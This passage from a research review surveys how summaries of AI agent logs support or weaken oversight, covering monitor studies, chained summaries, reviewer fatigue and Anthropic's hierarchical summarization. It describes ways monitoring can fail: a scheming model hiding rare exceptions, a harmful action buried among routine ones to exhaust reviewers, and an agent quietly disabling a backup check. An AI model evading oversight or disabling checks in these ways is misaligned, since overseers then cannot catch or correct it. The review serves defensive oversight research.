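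Gemma's translation accuracy peaked when summaries were limited to 150 tokens for Opus's and 200 for the others, then fell by 4 to 8 points as the limit rose. The researchers think the longer summaries stated the same rules in more words, which made them harder to apply. Gemma's accuracy at checking translations instead rose to 77 percent at around 300 tokens and then leveled off. Each wrong translation broke a single rule, so a checker had to notice only one problem, while a translator had to get everything right. Qwen translated no better with a summary than with the glossary alone, but Opus's summary raised its accuracy at checking from 51 to 64 percent.

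This is encouraging, because reviewers mostly check work instead of producing it. But half of the translations in the test were wrong, and serious events in real logs are much rarer. If Gemma were equally accurate on right and wrong translations, and only one translation in a hundred were wrong, about 97 percent of the translations it rejected would be correct.

The summarizers also handled bad evidence differently. When the researchers gave half of the examples a wrong word order, Opus often declined to state a word order, while Sonnet still stated one. Opus corrected the reader's false belief about a rule in 44 of the 48 languages when told of that belief, but it left out a rule in only two when told that the reader already knew it. A summarizer that repeats known rules fills part of a short report with things the reviewer doesn't need.

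All of this assumes that the summarizer is trying to help. The researchers state that summarization does not help if the strong model is scheming against its overseer. Their measure would probably not expose such a model, since the model could hide one rare exception with almost no drop in its score.

### Summaries of harmful computer use

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested summaries on a task closer to real oversight. They gave 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, to agents built on nine models, and used four models as monitors. The monitors flagged 77 percent of the tasks on average when they saw the instruction, the agent's reasoning and its actions, and about 65 percent when they saw only the actions. The second figure leaves out tasks that the agent refused immediately.

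They also tried hierarchical summaries, a method described by Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic. The summaries raised the share of tasks flagged by up to 13 percent, with a larger gain for the newer of two monitors. If the figure means percentage points, that is about seven more tasks out of 52.

A report on the whole run may help because single actions, such as copying photographs to another folder, often look harmless. The agent's reasoning usually helps too, but it can mislead. In one case, an agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. The monitor that saw only the commands flagged this as harmful, but the one that also read the reasoning accepted it as a legitimate stress test.

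The result for hierarchical summaries is weak evidence, though. Every task was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent, and Tian and colleagues report no false alarm rate. The summaries may have helped the monitors recognize harm or only made the monitors more suspicious. The researchers tested the method on a single agent, and most runs in the benchmark ended within ten steps, which makes it a very different test from a log of 2,400 tool calls.

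### Summaries written from earlier summaries

Long logs usually require summaries of summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost this way in 56 small text games with hidden rules. A player sees a screen, types short actions and scores up to five marks before the game ends. In one game, the player must match two dials to the signals of two lamps and finish an operation within three moves, and nothing on the screen explains this.

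Each game has between five and eight rules, and its designer's note states them all in at most 300 characters. All six models in the study averaged at least 4.6 out of 5 with that note and at most 2.2 without it. So if a model leaves the rules out of its own 300-character note, lack of space can't be the reason.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received a 300-character note from the one before and wrote a new note for the next. The starting situation changed each round, so a note helped only if it contained something true in general.

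All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chains had typically reached the level that a single agent reached after about four. The notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from experience.

Two further versions of the experiment show where the loss came from. These are the scores of one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the last four rounds of the ten games where its loss was largest:

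| What each player had to go on | Average score, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier rounds | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round. Compressing the record once lowered the score by about 0.8 marks, and compressing it repeatedly lowered the score by another 1.8. Writing each note from the full record therefore recovered 70 percent of the loss. It recovered 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each on its own ten worst games.

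These percentages may be somewhat too high, because chance usually accounts for part of the loss in games picked for their large losses. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 marks (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 it had lost, or 61 percent.

Liu's explanation for the loss is that some rules take several rounds to discover and until then exist only as scattered observations. A writer who doesn't know that an observation matters leaves it out, so the next player can't compare it with others. The results fit this explanation well. In the 13 games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve alone within two rounds, the chain lost almost nothing (0.03 marks). In the 23 that it solved after the fourth round or never, the chain lost 1.01 marks. In its notes, 89 percent of correctly stated rules survived into the next note, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 percent of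 the time, and a false one was corrected only 16 percent of the time.

Liu also asked writers to revise the old note instead of starting again, to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out. These instructions hardly helped, and none came close to the benefit of reading the record. Longer notes did help. The ordinary chain scored 3.83 with 1,500-character notes, compared with 3.47 for a 300-character note written from the full record. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations that nobody has interpreted yet.

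The disabled backup check in the database job is one such observation, because it looks unimportant until the agent deletes the old backup hours later. The data-processing inequality implies that a summary can't recover information that earlier summaries lost, and Liu's experiment shows that the practical harm can be large.

Liu's numbers won't carry over directly. Liu's writers could read the full record of up to eight short games, but a 3-million-token log is too long to read at once, so a summarizer would have to search it or request particular passages. The pipeline in the database example also compresses the record twice instead of eight times, so it should lose less. Liu measured how well the next agent played, not whether a reader noticed misconduct.

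Agents may lose much less when they can look things up outside the summary. The coding agents that Salle and colleagues tested could reread their own files, and they maintained their scores through many rounds of summarizing. In both experiments, access to the original material seems to have mattered more than the quality of the summary.

### Retelling a text and condensing a book

Liu's agents had to work out what was worth passing on, whereas *Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) studied chains in which the source already states everything. A person or a model condensed a paragraph to 50 or 60 words, the next one rewrote that version at the same length, and so on for five steps. The researchers used a language model to estimate how far the result followed logically from the original. Chains of people scored 0.46, and chains of models scored 0.66 to 0.82, depending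 on the model.

Acharjee and colleagues conclude that chains of models drift the most, but in their results the average change in meaning per step was larger for people (0.24) than for models (0.11 to 0.21). Mixed chains of people and models scored about 0.8, but these had two steps instead of five, so the comparison isn't fair.

Their main measure can detect false additions but not omissions, which is another limitation that matters for oversight. For example, the summary "The agent moved some tables" would get a perfect score because it follows logically from the log of the database job, even though it omits nearly everything. The study's separate index of invented content is almost exactly one minus this score, so it adds no independent evidence.

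*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) likewise reports that distortion builds up when models repeatedly process their own output, for example by translating a text through a series of languages. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the distortion. This is compatible with Liu's finding that instructions made little difference, because an instruction can keep a model close to the text it is given but can't supply evidence missing from that text.

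OpenAI encountered several of these problems when it trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, as described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so the system cut a book into sections, summarized each one, joined the summaries and repeated the process until a single summary remained. People who had read the books gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, but on average they rated the model's summaries well below human-written ones.

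The whole-book summaries also received lower ratings than any of the individual steps. At each step, the raters judged a summary only against the text the model had just condensed. If that text was a faulty summary, a faithful condensation of it could still get a high rating. A company that checks each stage of its pipeline separately could likewise find that every stage looks fine while the final report is poor.

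Wu and colleagues also had a model answer questions about the books. Its answers matched the correct ones better when it read the summaries one level below the top than when it read the top-level summary (21.0 against 18.5 on a word-overlap score), although the lower level also contained more text.

Some errors came from a lack of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. The researchers also expected trouble with clues in mystery novels, whose importance becomes clear only later, and with resentment that builds through details too small for any chapter summary. Summaries could similarly miss an agent gradually exceeding its permissions.

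Changing where the system cut the book produced noticeably different summaries, even when the model's output had no randomness. This suggests a simple check in which an overseer summarizes the same log with two different sets of cuts and looks for events that appear in only one version. The check would miss events that the summarizer omits as trivial wherever the cuts fall.

Current models can take in far more text than GPT-3 could, so they need fewer layers of summaries to cover a book. Agent logs of millions of tokens still require layered summaries.

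### When the text doesn't contain the answer

Sometimes a reader fails because the necessary information isn't there. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested this with an assistant that holds personal data for many customers. A customer asks for the delivery address on file, and the assistant gives one. If it is another customer's address but looks just as plausible, nobody can detect the leak from that exchange alone. Xu expresses the limit as

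$$\text{BA} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

BA (balanced accuracy) is the average of the share of leaks a monitor blocks and the share of clean exchanges it approves. P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of transcripts without and with a leak. TV (total variation distance) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of transcripts. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

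Xu's experiments used transcripts, but the same reasoning applies to summaries. Suppose an agent disables a backup check in some runs, and a summarizer mentions this in 60 percent of its reports on those runs and never in its reports on other runs. If the reports don't differ in any other way, the distance is 0.6, and no reader, however capable, can have a balanced accuracy above 80 percent without more information. A reader can reach 80 percent by flagging every report that mentions a disabled check, which catches 60 percent of the bad runs and approves all the good ones.

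Xu ran nine models as monitors. When the transcripts with and without leaks were statistically identical, no monitor could do better than chance, and all nine performed at chance. Xu then made some leaks visible by using the wrong kind of data, such as giving the blood type "O+" as a delivery address. When every leak was of this kind, a 20-line program scored 100 percent, while the models averaged 60.9 percent and the best scored 70 percent.

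Adding one sentence to ask whether the value was of the right kind for the request raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The added sentence made no difference when the transcripts contained no information about the leak. A reader's failure therefore doesn't prove that a summary omitted something, because the reader may only have needed a better question.

Xu also tested ways of supplying the missing information. Telling the models to imagine a second run with different data from other customers left them at 50.4 percent. Giving them a real second run and a rule for comparing the two raised them to 90 percent. Six models scored 100 percent when they had the correct value on file and a comparison rule. Likewise, asking a model to think harder about a summary can't replace checking the log or testing the backup.

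The models could reply that they couldn't verify a case, but they did so in only 12.6 percent of undecidable cases. A small Llama model approved 98 percent of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of clean exchanges. A confident verdict from a model that read a summary is therefore poor evidence that the summary contained enough information to support the verdict.

Models were also unreliable at checking the test. Two of them certified all 40 scenarios in an early version as undecidable, but the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which revealed the leak. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings. The monitors were fairly old, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o among the strongest, so newer ones would probably do better on visible leaks, but the limit for invisible leaks doesn't depend on the model.

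### When developers shorten the reasoning

Information can also go missing before anyone writes a summary, because the agent's own reasoning may leave it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* reports that monitors still do far better when they read the reasoning than when they read only actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that reads only the visible answer would miss 55.4 percent of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledges the influence of a misleading hint.

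Summaries of reasoning are a compromise between the two. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that summaries may remove doubts and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The concern is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

Developers have a financial reason to shorten the reasoning itself, since every token costs money. One method is to add a length penalty during training. In the version that Luc Feron and a collaborator tested in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, the reward for a correct answer is

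$$R = 1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. Here z is how far the response's length lies above or below the average for correct responses to that problem, in standard deviations, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. A very short one earns nearly 1 and a very long one little more than 0.6.

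*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties as one reason why reasoning may become harder to monitor, but Feron and the collaborator found that it became easier to monitor. They trained two small models on mathematics problems with a length penalty, then gave them multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning presented the hint as grounds for the choice. The share of cases in which it did rose as the penalty made the reasoning shorter.

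An earlier paper had found the opposite because it counted any mention of the hint, even if the model then claimed it would reason independently. Feron and the collaborator largely reproduced that result when they used the same definition. Both counts matter for oversight. A clear admission is better evidence, but a reviewer can learn even from a passing mention that the hint was there and might have had an effect.

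Other researchers measured whether a monitor could use a model's reasoning to work out a key hidden fact about what the model was doing. After controlling for accuracy, they found that length penalties had no consistent effect. The evidence is too mixed to say whether shorter reasoning generally helps or hurts oversight, so developers would have to test the effect on their own models.

A side effect of the penalty may matter more for summarizers. Feron and a collaborator gave a model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the errors. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84 percent of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no mistakes. Telling it to think step by step restored the word-by-word check. The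 experiment used one small model and one text, but a summarizer trained to save tokens could plausibly skim a log in the same way and miss its only important line.

### From model readers to people

Xu's limit also applies to people, because it holds for every possible reader. If a summarizer produces the same reports for safe and unsafe runs, a human expert can't tell from the reports which runs were safe. The models' failures are weaker evidence of how people would perform, since most people would notice that a blood type is not an address.

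If a model answers correctly from a summary but not without it, the summary contains something useful, but a person may still overlook it or not know enough to see why it matters. A summary's usefulness also depends on which model reads it. Opus's best summary helped Gemma as much as 100 examples but did not improve Qwen's translations. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which the usefulness of reasoning summaries for predicting whether an answer was correct varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether it could see the original question. A ranking of summarizers based on one model reader may not hold for another model, let alone for a person.

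Experiments with models are especially likely to underestimate how much length hinders human reviewers. Gemma checked translations just as well with longer summaries, but it doesn't get tired or run out of time as people do. Participants in the *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) study found long reasoning text repetitive and poorly structured, and they struggled to form a coherent picture of it. A token limit that suits a model could therefore be too high for a reviewer with 12 reports to read.

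People may also cope differently with repeated summarizing. Liu adapted the design from a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games and learned roughly as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Liu's models did not keep up in this way, but their task was harder because the starting situation changed every round and many of the rules took more than one round to discover. In the retelling study, people did worse than models. Liu's games have a graphical version that people can play, so researchers could test people and models on the same rules.

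## Studies of people who review AI work

People can check an AI agent's work several times, feel sure of it and still miss what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants could submit the code only after it passed an automatic check, and the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the check exposed in two, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. In those last two tasks, the passed check was a one-bit summary that left out the defect participants needed to find.

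Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there are results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

The researchers traced how far each participant got:

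| Step reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.) In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with cancelled charges would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

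The biggest drop came before participants had any useful evidence. Once they had it, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. This is encouraging for summaries, since a summarizer could supply the evidence that most reviewers never produce. But people who think of the right test are probably better than average at reading its result. Among AI agents, having the evidence seems to help much less. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a model to annotate 95 failed runs and found that evidence against the error had appeared before the failure in 72 percent of them. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it.

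After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second three, up from 28 percent. Their checks were better targeted, though not more frequent. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive. The overall rate of 39 percent doesn't generalize, because the rate ranged from 8 percent on the hardest task to 75 percent on the easiest.

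### Comparing condensed evidence with the full source

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closest to a trial of summaries against full records. They paid 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

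| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row follows from the others. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the share of wrong answers that a group catches is

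$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{w}\right)$$

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the explanation group was statistically significantly worse at catching errors. It made up for this by accepting about 98 percent of the correct answers. If only one answer in a hundred had been wrong and people had judged the same way, this group would have had the highest overall accuracy, about 97 percent compared with 91 percent with the full article, but it would still have missed 60 percent of the errors.

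However, the researchers had instructed the model to write explanations justifying each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answer. The experiment therefore tests one-sided summaries presented as independent checks better than it tests summaries in general. People with the full article were also more accurate than those with the explanation for answers that combined several facts, but the type of evidence made no clear difference for simple answers, such as where a study took place.

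Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, used real agent logs in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent whose interface shows a log of its steps with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

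The second study tried three shorter formats. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when they saw a short text with citations, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. A summary of the agent's plan could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if the agent carried out the plan badly.

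In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements to the log and linked each item to the passages behind it. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary log (230 seconds instead of 271), but their accuracy hardly changed (77 percent instead of 73). When they accepted a wrong result, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 without it. The researchers had written the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement had a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Links to the record can't make an ideal reader worse off, but these participants may have taken the check marks as a reason to worry less.

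### Moving between the summary and the raw output

Links also don't help a reviewer who doesn't open them. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pieces of writing to decide which one a person had written without AI, and in 76 percent of responses they never expanded the text. That task is quite different from reviewing an agent, but developers seem to have similar habits. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review.

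Spot checks work better when the reviewer has a guide to where to look. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher used plots to check labels for when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He first plotted the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't move in opposite directions, the analysis had already gone wrong. A second plot showed the leg's speed, the cutoff between "ground" and "swing", and the periods when the fly was walking, since the labels are meaningless when it is standing still or grooming. A trained classifier might also have been valid, but he could see the cutoff's effect on the screen.

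These plots condense a large table of coordinates, and the researcher can compare them with what he knows independently of the agent. He couldn't do this with a written report that the legs were labeled successfully. For the database job, a table of row counts from both databases, produced by ordinary code, would serve a similar purpose. The raw output is still necessary, because even a good plot can look plausible when the labels are off by one video frame.

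### Critiques as an aid to reviewers

Another way to direct a reviewer's attention is to have a model criticize the summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they asked people to list the flaws in summaries and let them consult the original passages, which were up to 3,840 tokens long. When people were also given eight critiques from a model, they found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. The share of their critiques that were valid barely changed, at 71 percent with help and 73 percent without.

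Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers found it 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without. Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content. Such critiques are especially useful for oversight because a critic that has read the source can turn an omission into a claim that the reviewer can check, such as "the summary doesn't mention that the agent turned off the backup check". Reviewers who had help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, even though the passages were hundreds of times shorter than the database log. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models recognize flaws that they leave out of their critiques, with no clear improvement in larger models.

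Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). For naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with OpenAI's critic did not outperform the critic alone.

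Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found one arrangement in which people improved accuracy. The task was to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. A model was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Leaving only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing them the evidence the model had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

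Showing the raters the model's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much, while showing them search results and quotations did not. Similarly, participants in the study by Irons and colleagues caught more errors with retrieved paragraphs than with an explanation that argued for the answer. These findings are a good reason to show a reviewer the relevant log lines before the summarizer's verdict, or without it. However, the benefit may not last. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate.

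### Attention limits how much a summary can carry

The usable rate of a summary, meaning how much information it can convey that a reviewer will use, depends more on attention than on length. The 12 reports from the database example total about 4,500 words and take 18 minutes to read. If checking each one took 10.8 minutes, as in the coding tasks where participants fixed the defect, checking all 12 would take more than two hours. Halving the reports would save nine minutes of reading, but the reviewer might spend longer than that searching the logs for what was missing.

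*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that developers who had AI help in understanding code reported a higher workload than those without it, and that the extra load was roughly the same for small and large pieces of code. The proposed explanation is that developers with AI help had to compare the AI's account with their own understanding as well as read the code. They would still have to make that comparison if the text were shorter.

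Reviewers may also get worse as the number of cases grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - C)\big)$$

where C is the number of reviews the person can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20 percent from the 65th onward. Turan applied this to 125 actions, two thirds of them dangerous by Turan's own labels. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent let 42 percent through, because the tired reviewer had been approving more dangerous actions than the automatic filter would have.

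This result comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed it in people. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that measures how quickly real reviewers tire. The formula assumes the fatigue that produces the effect and leaves out breaks and second reviewers. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas participants in the coding study failed to fix 26 of 36 silent defects in the first round.

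The model shows a plausible method of attack, in which an agent, or someone controlling it, buries one harmful action among many routine ones. In the simulation, when the filter escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40 percent of the time. When the filter escalated 26 percent, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 routine actions.

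### Disagreement about what is relevant

A miss rate also depends on who decides what the summary should have included. Turan had three reviewers sort the 125 actions into those that are safe, those that need approval and those that the system should block. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.52 is about halfway between chance and full agreement. However, the three reviewers were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character. The figure therefore isn't a measurement of how far people agree.

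It still illustrates how much the miss rate depends on the standard for calling an action safe. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe, leaving 38 to report, while the cautious one called 45 safe, leaving 80. A summarizer that reported exactly the pragmatic character's 38 would have a miss rate of zero by the pragmatic standard and at least 52 percent by the cautious one.

People differ in similar ways. In one task, an aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different price used: the average, the highest, or the weekend price. In another task, one of the three saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. People can also misread a label that seems simple. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten developers judged cases from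 source fragments and from organized ledgers, scoring 18 out of 20 with the fragments and 20 with the ledgers. Both errors came from one developer, who correctly concluded that the code needed repair but called the evidence "adequate" because it was enough to reject the code, when the label meant enough to approve it.

A promise to miss no more than 1 percent of serious actions means little if reviewers disagree about far more than 1 percent of them. An overseer can get closer agreement on concrete events, such as "the agent turned off a check", than on "risky behavior", but a list of such events won't include harms that nobody foresaw. For "risky behavior", it would be more honest to report the miss rate separately under each of several reviewers' standards than to average the rates.

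### What short paid studies can't show

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in daily work. The agent's code was wrong in two thirds of the programming tasks, as were half of the results in the third interface study. People who expect errors look for them, and one programmer began to suspect a trap after failing a task. A reviewer whose last 500 runs were fine may look much less closely. But another programmer made less effort because nothing was at stake, and a reviewer responsible for real customer records might try harder. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so reviewers could catch a larger or smaller share of errors in daily work than they did in these experiments.

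Irons and colleagues also excluded people who hadn't opened enough of the evidence. That makes sense when comparing types of evidence, but a company's reviewers will include some who approve a run without opening anything. The experiment lasted about 17 minutes, which is too short to learn much about fatigue. The judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* got neither better nor worse over a session, and the programmers improved, but we can't infer from either result how reviewers would perform six months into the job.

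Records of real work have the opposite weakness. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions between coding agents and their ordinary users. Code changes left largely to the agent introduced detected security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people made alone. The agents rarely signaled uncertainty, so users had to find these problems themselves. The vulnerability figures don't show whether a user examined the code and missed the flaw or never looked. To find out, a company could add runs with known problems to its reviewers' normal queue and record, over several months, which runs they opened and which problems they caught.

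## Summaries and searches in working oversight systems

Some developers already review real traffic through summaries and have published some of what they learned. Anthropic built one such system for the October 2024 launch of computer use, which let its model Claude operate a computer on a user's behalf. The company expected spam and fraud, but it also wanted to catch harms nobody had thought of and users whose requests looked harmless one at a time. Sumers and colleagues described the method, called hierarchical summarization, in February 2025.

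### From one interaction to a report on a user

The system works in four steps:

1. A model reads one interaction, including any images, and writes a structured summary with the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report that breaks down what the user does, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
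3. The model's instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and it assigns the user's activity to one of them. The tiers determine which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of prompts. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a sensible addition to the citations. A summarizer that picks its own evidence could cite the three worst interactions of a mostly harmless user, and a random sample would show that those three were not typical. A random sample is much less useful for finding something rare. If one in a hundred of a user's interactions is harmful, a random sample of 20 will include a harmful one only 18 percent of the time.

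The instructions also tell the model to flag anything overtly harmful, even if it isn't on the list of harms. This is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not listed.

The weak point is step 4, where the reviewer opens the original interactions only if the report looks suspicious. If the report leaves out the offence, the reviewer moves on. Sumers and colleagues work this way because having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and would be impractical at this scale. But they measured the recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments. A harmful user whose report looked innocent would probably count as harmless in that comparison, which would make the measured recall too high.

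### What the 96 and 98 percent ratings mean

Anthropic's staff also checked the summaries of single interactions against the originals, rating accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". With "Mostly" counted as good enough, 96 percent of the summaries were sufficiently accurate and 98 percent were sufficiently complete. The summarizer was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so current models would probably do better.

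These are good results for a summarizer, and they make it unlikely that it often invented events. They reveal much less about harmful interactions. If a share f of all the summaries fails and a share h of the sampled interactions is harmful, the failures could all fall on the harmful ones, so the share of harmful interactions with a failed summary can be as high as

$$m_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{h}\right)$$

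With 2 percent of summaries incomplete, the limit depends on the mix:

| Harmful share of the sample | Highest possible share of harmful interactions with an incomplete summary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% |

The sample combined ordinary use with internal red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke harmful behavior. Sumers and colleagues don't report the size of the sample or the mix of the two. If half of it was red-teaming, the 98 percent rating is quite reassuring, at least for harms as obvious as the ones the staff staged. But if only 1 percent of the cases were harmful, the summarizer could have failed on every one of them and still received that rating. Separate ratings for the harmful interactions would have shown how well it handled them.

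The worst case in the table is unlikely, because a summarizer that had been told to look for harm would hardly fail only on harmful interactions. Still, errors could easily be more common there than elsewhere, since people who misuse a system often disguise what they are doing. (Anthropic withholds the exact prompt to make attacks on the summarizer harder.)

The completeness rating also depends on how well the raters read. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a rater has to find the missing detail in it before marking the summary down. A rater who skims will tend to overlook the same dull-looking line that the summarizer dropped. This may partly explain why completeness scored higher than accuracy, since false additions are easier to catch.

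Sumers and colleagues give no ratings for the reports on whole users. They say these reports are harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences, but were in practice highly reliable indicators of how people used the system.

### Tools for looking across many records

Anthropic's other summarizing system, Clio, summarizes interactions from many users and groups similar ones so that staff can see broad patterns of use. Hierarchical summarization instead examines individual users in depth, and it fails in different ways. Clio's clustering can reveal a practice spread thinly over thousands of accounts, but a single serious event probably won't form a group that anyone notices.

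Docent does something similar for the transcripts of AI agents. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization Transluce, presents it as a way to find broken tasks and unexpected behavior within minutes. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists summarizing, clustering and searching as Docent's main functions. If a researcher asks why a new coding model does worse than its predecessor, Docent's own agent plans what to read, compares failed runs with successful ones and writes a report.

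Transluce calls this reading plan the user's audit trail, because it connects each claim in the report to the runs behind it. The trail matters because, as Transluce warns, each step can cite only what it received directly, not the sources that earlier steps cited. Suppose Docent worked through the log of the invented database job in two rounds. If the second round read only the summaries from the first, its report could cite the summary of the third hour but not the line at 03:12 in which the agent turned off the backup check. To see that line, the reviewer would have to follow the plan back one more level, and a reviewer who checked only whether the report had citations could easily miss it.

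### Thirty summaries a week

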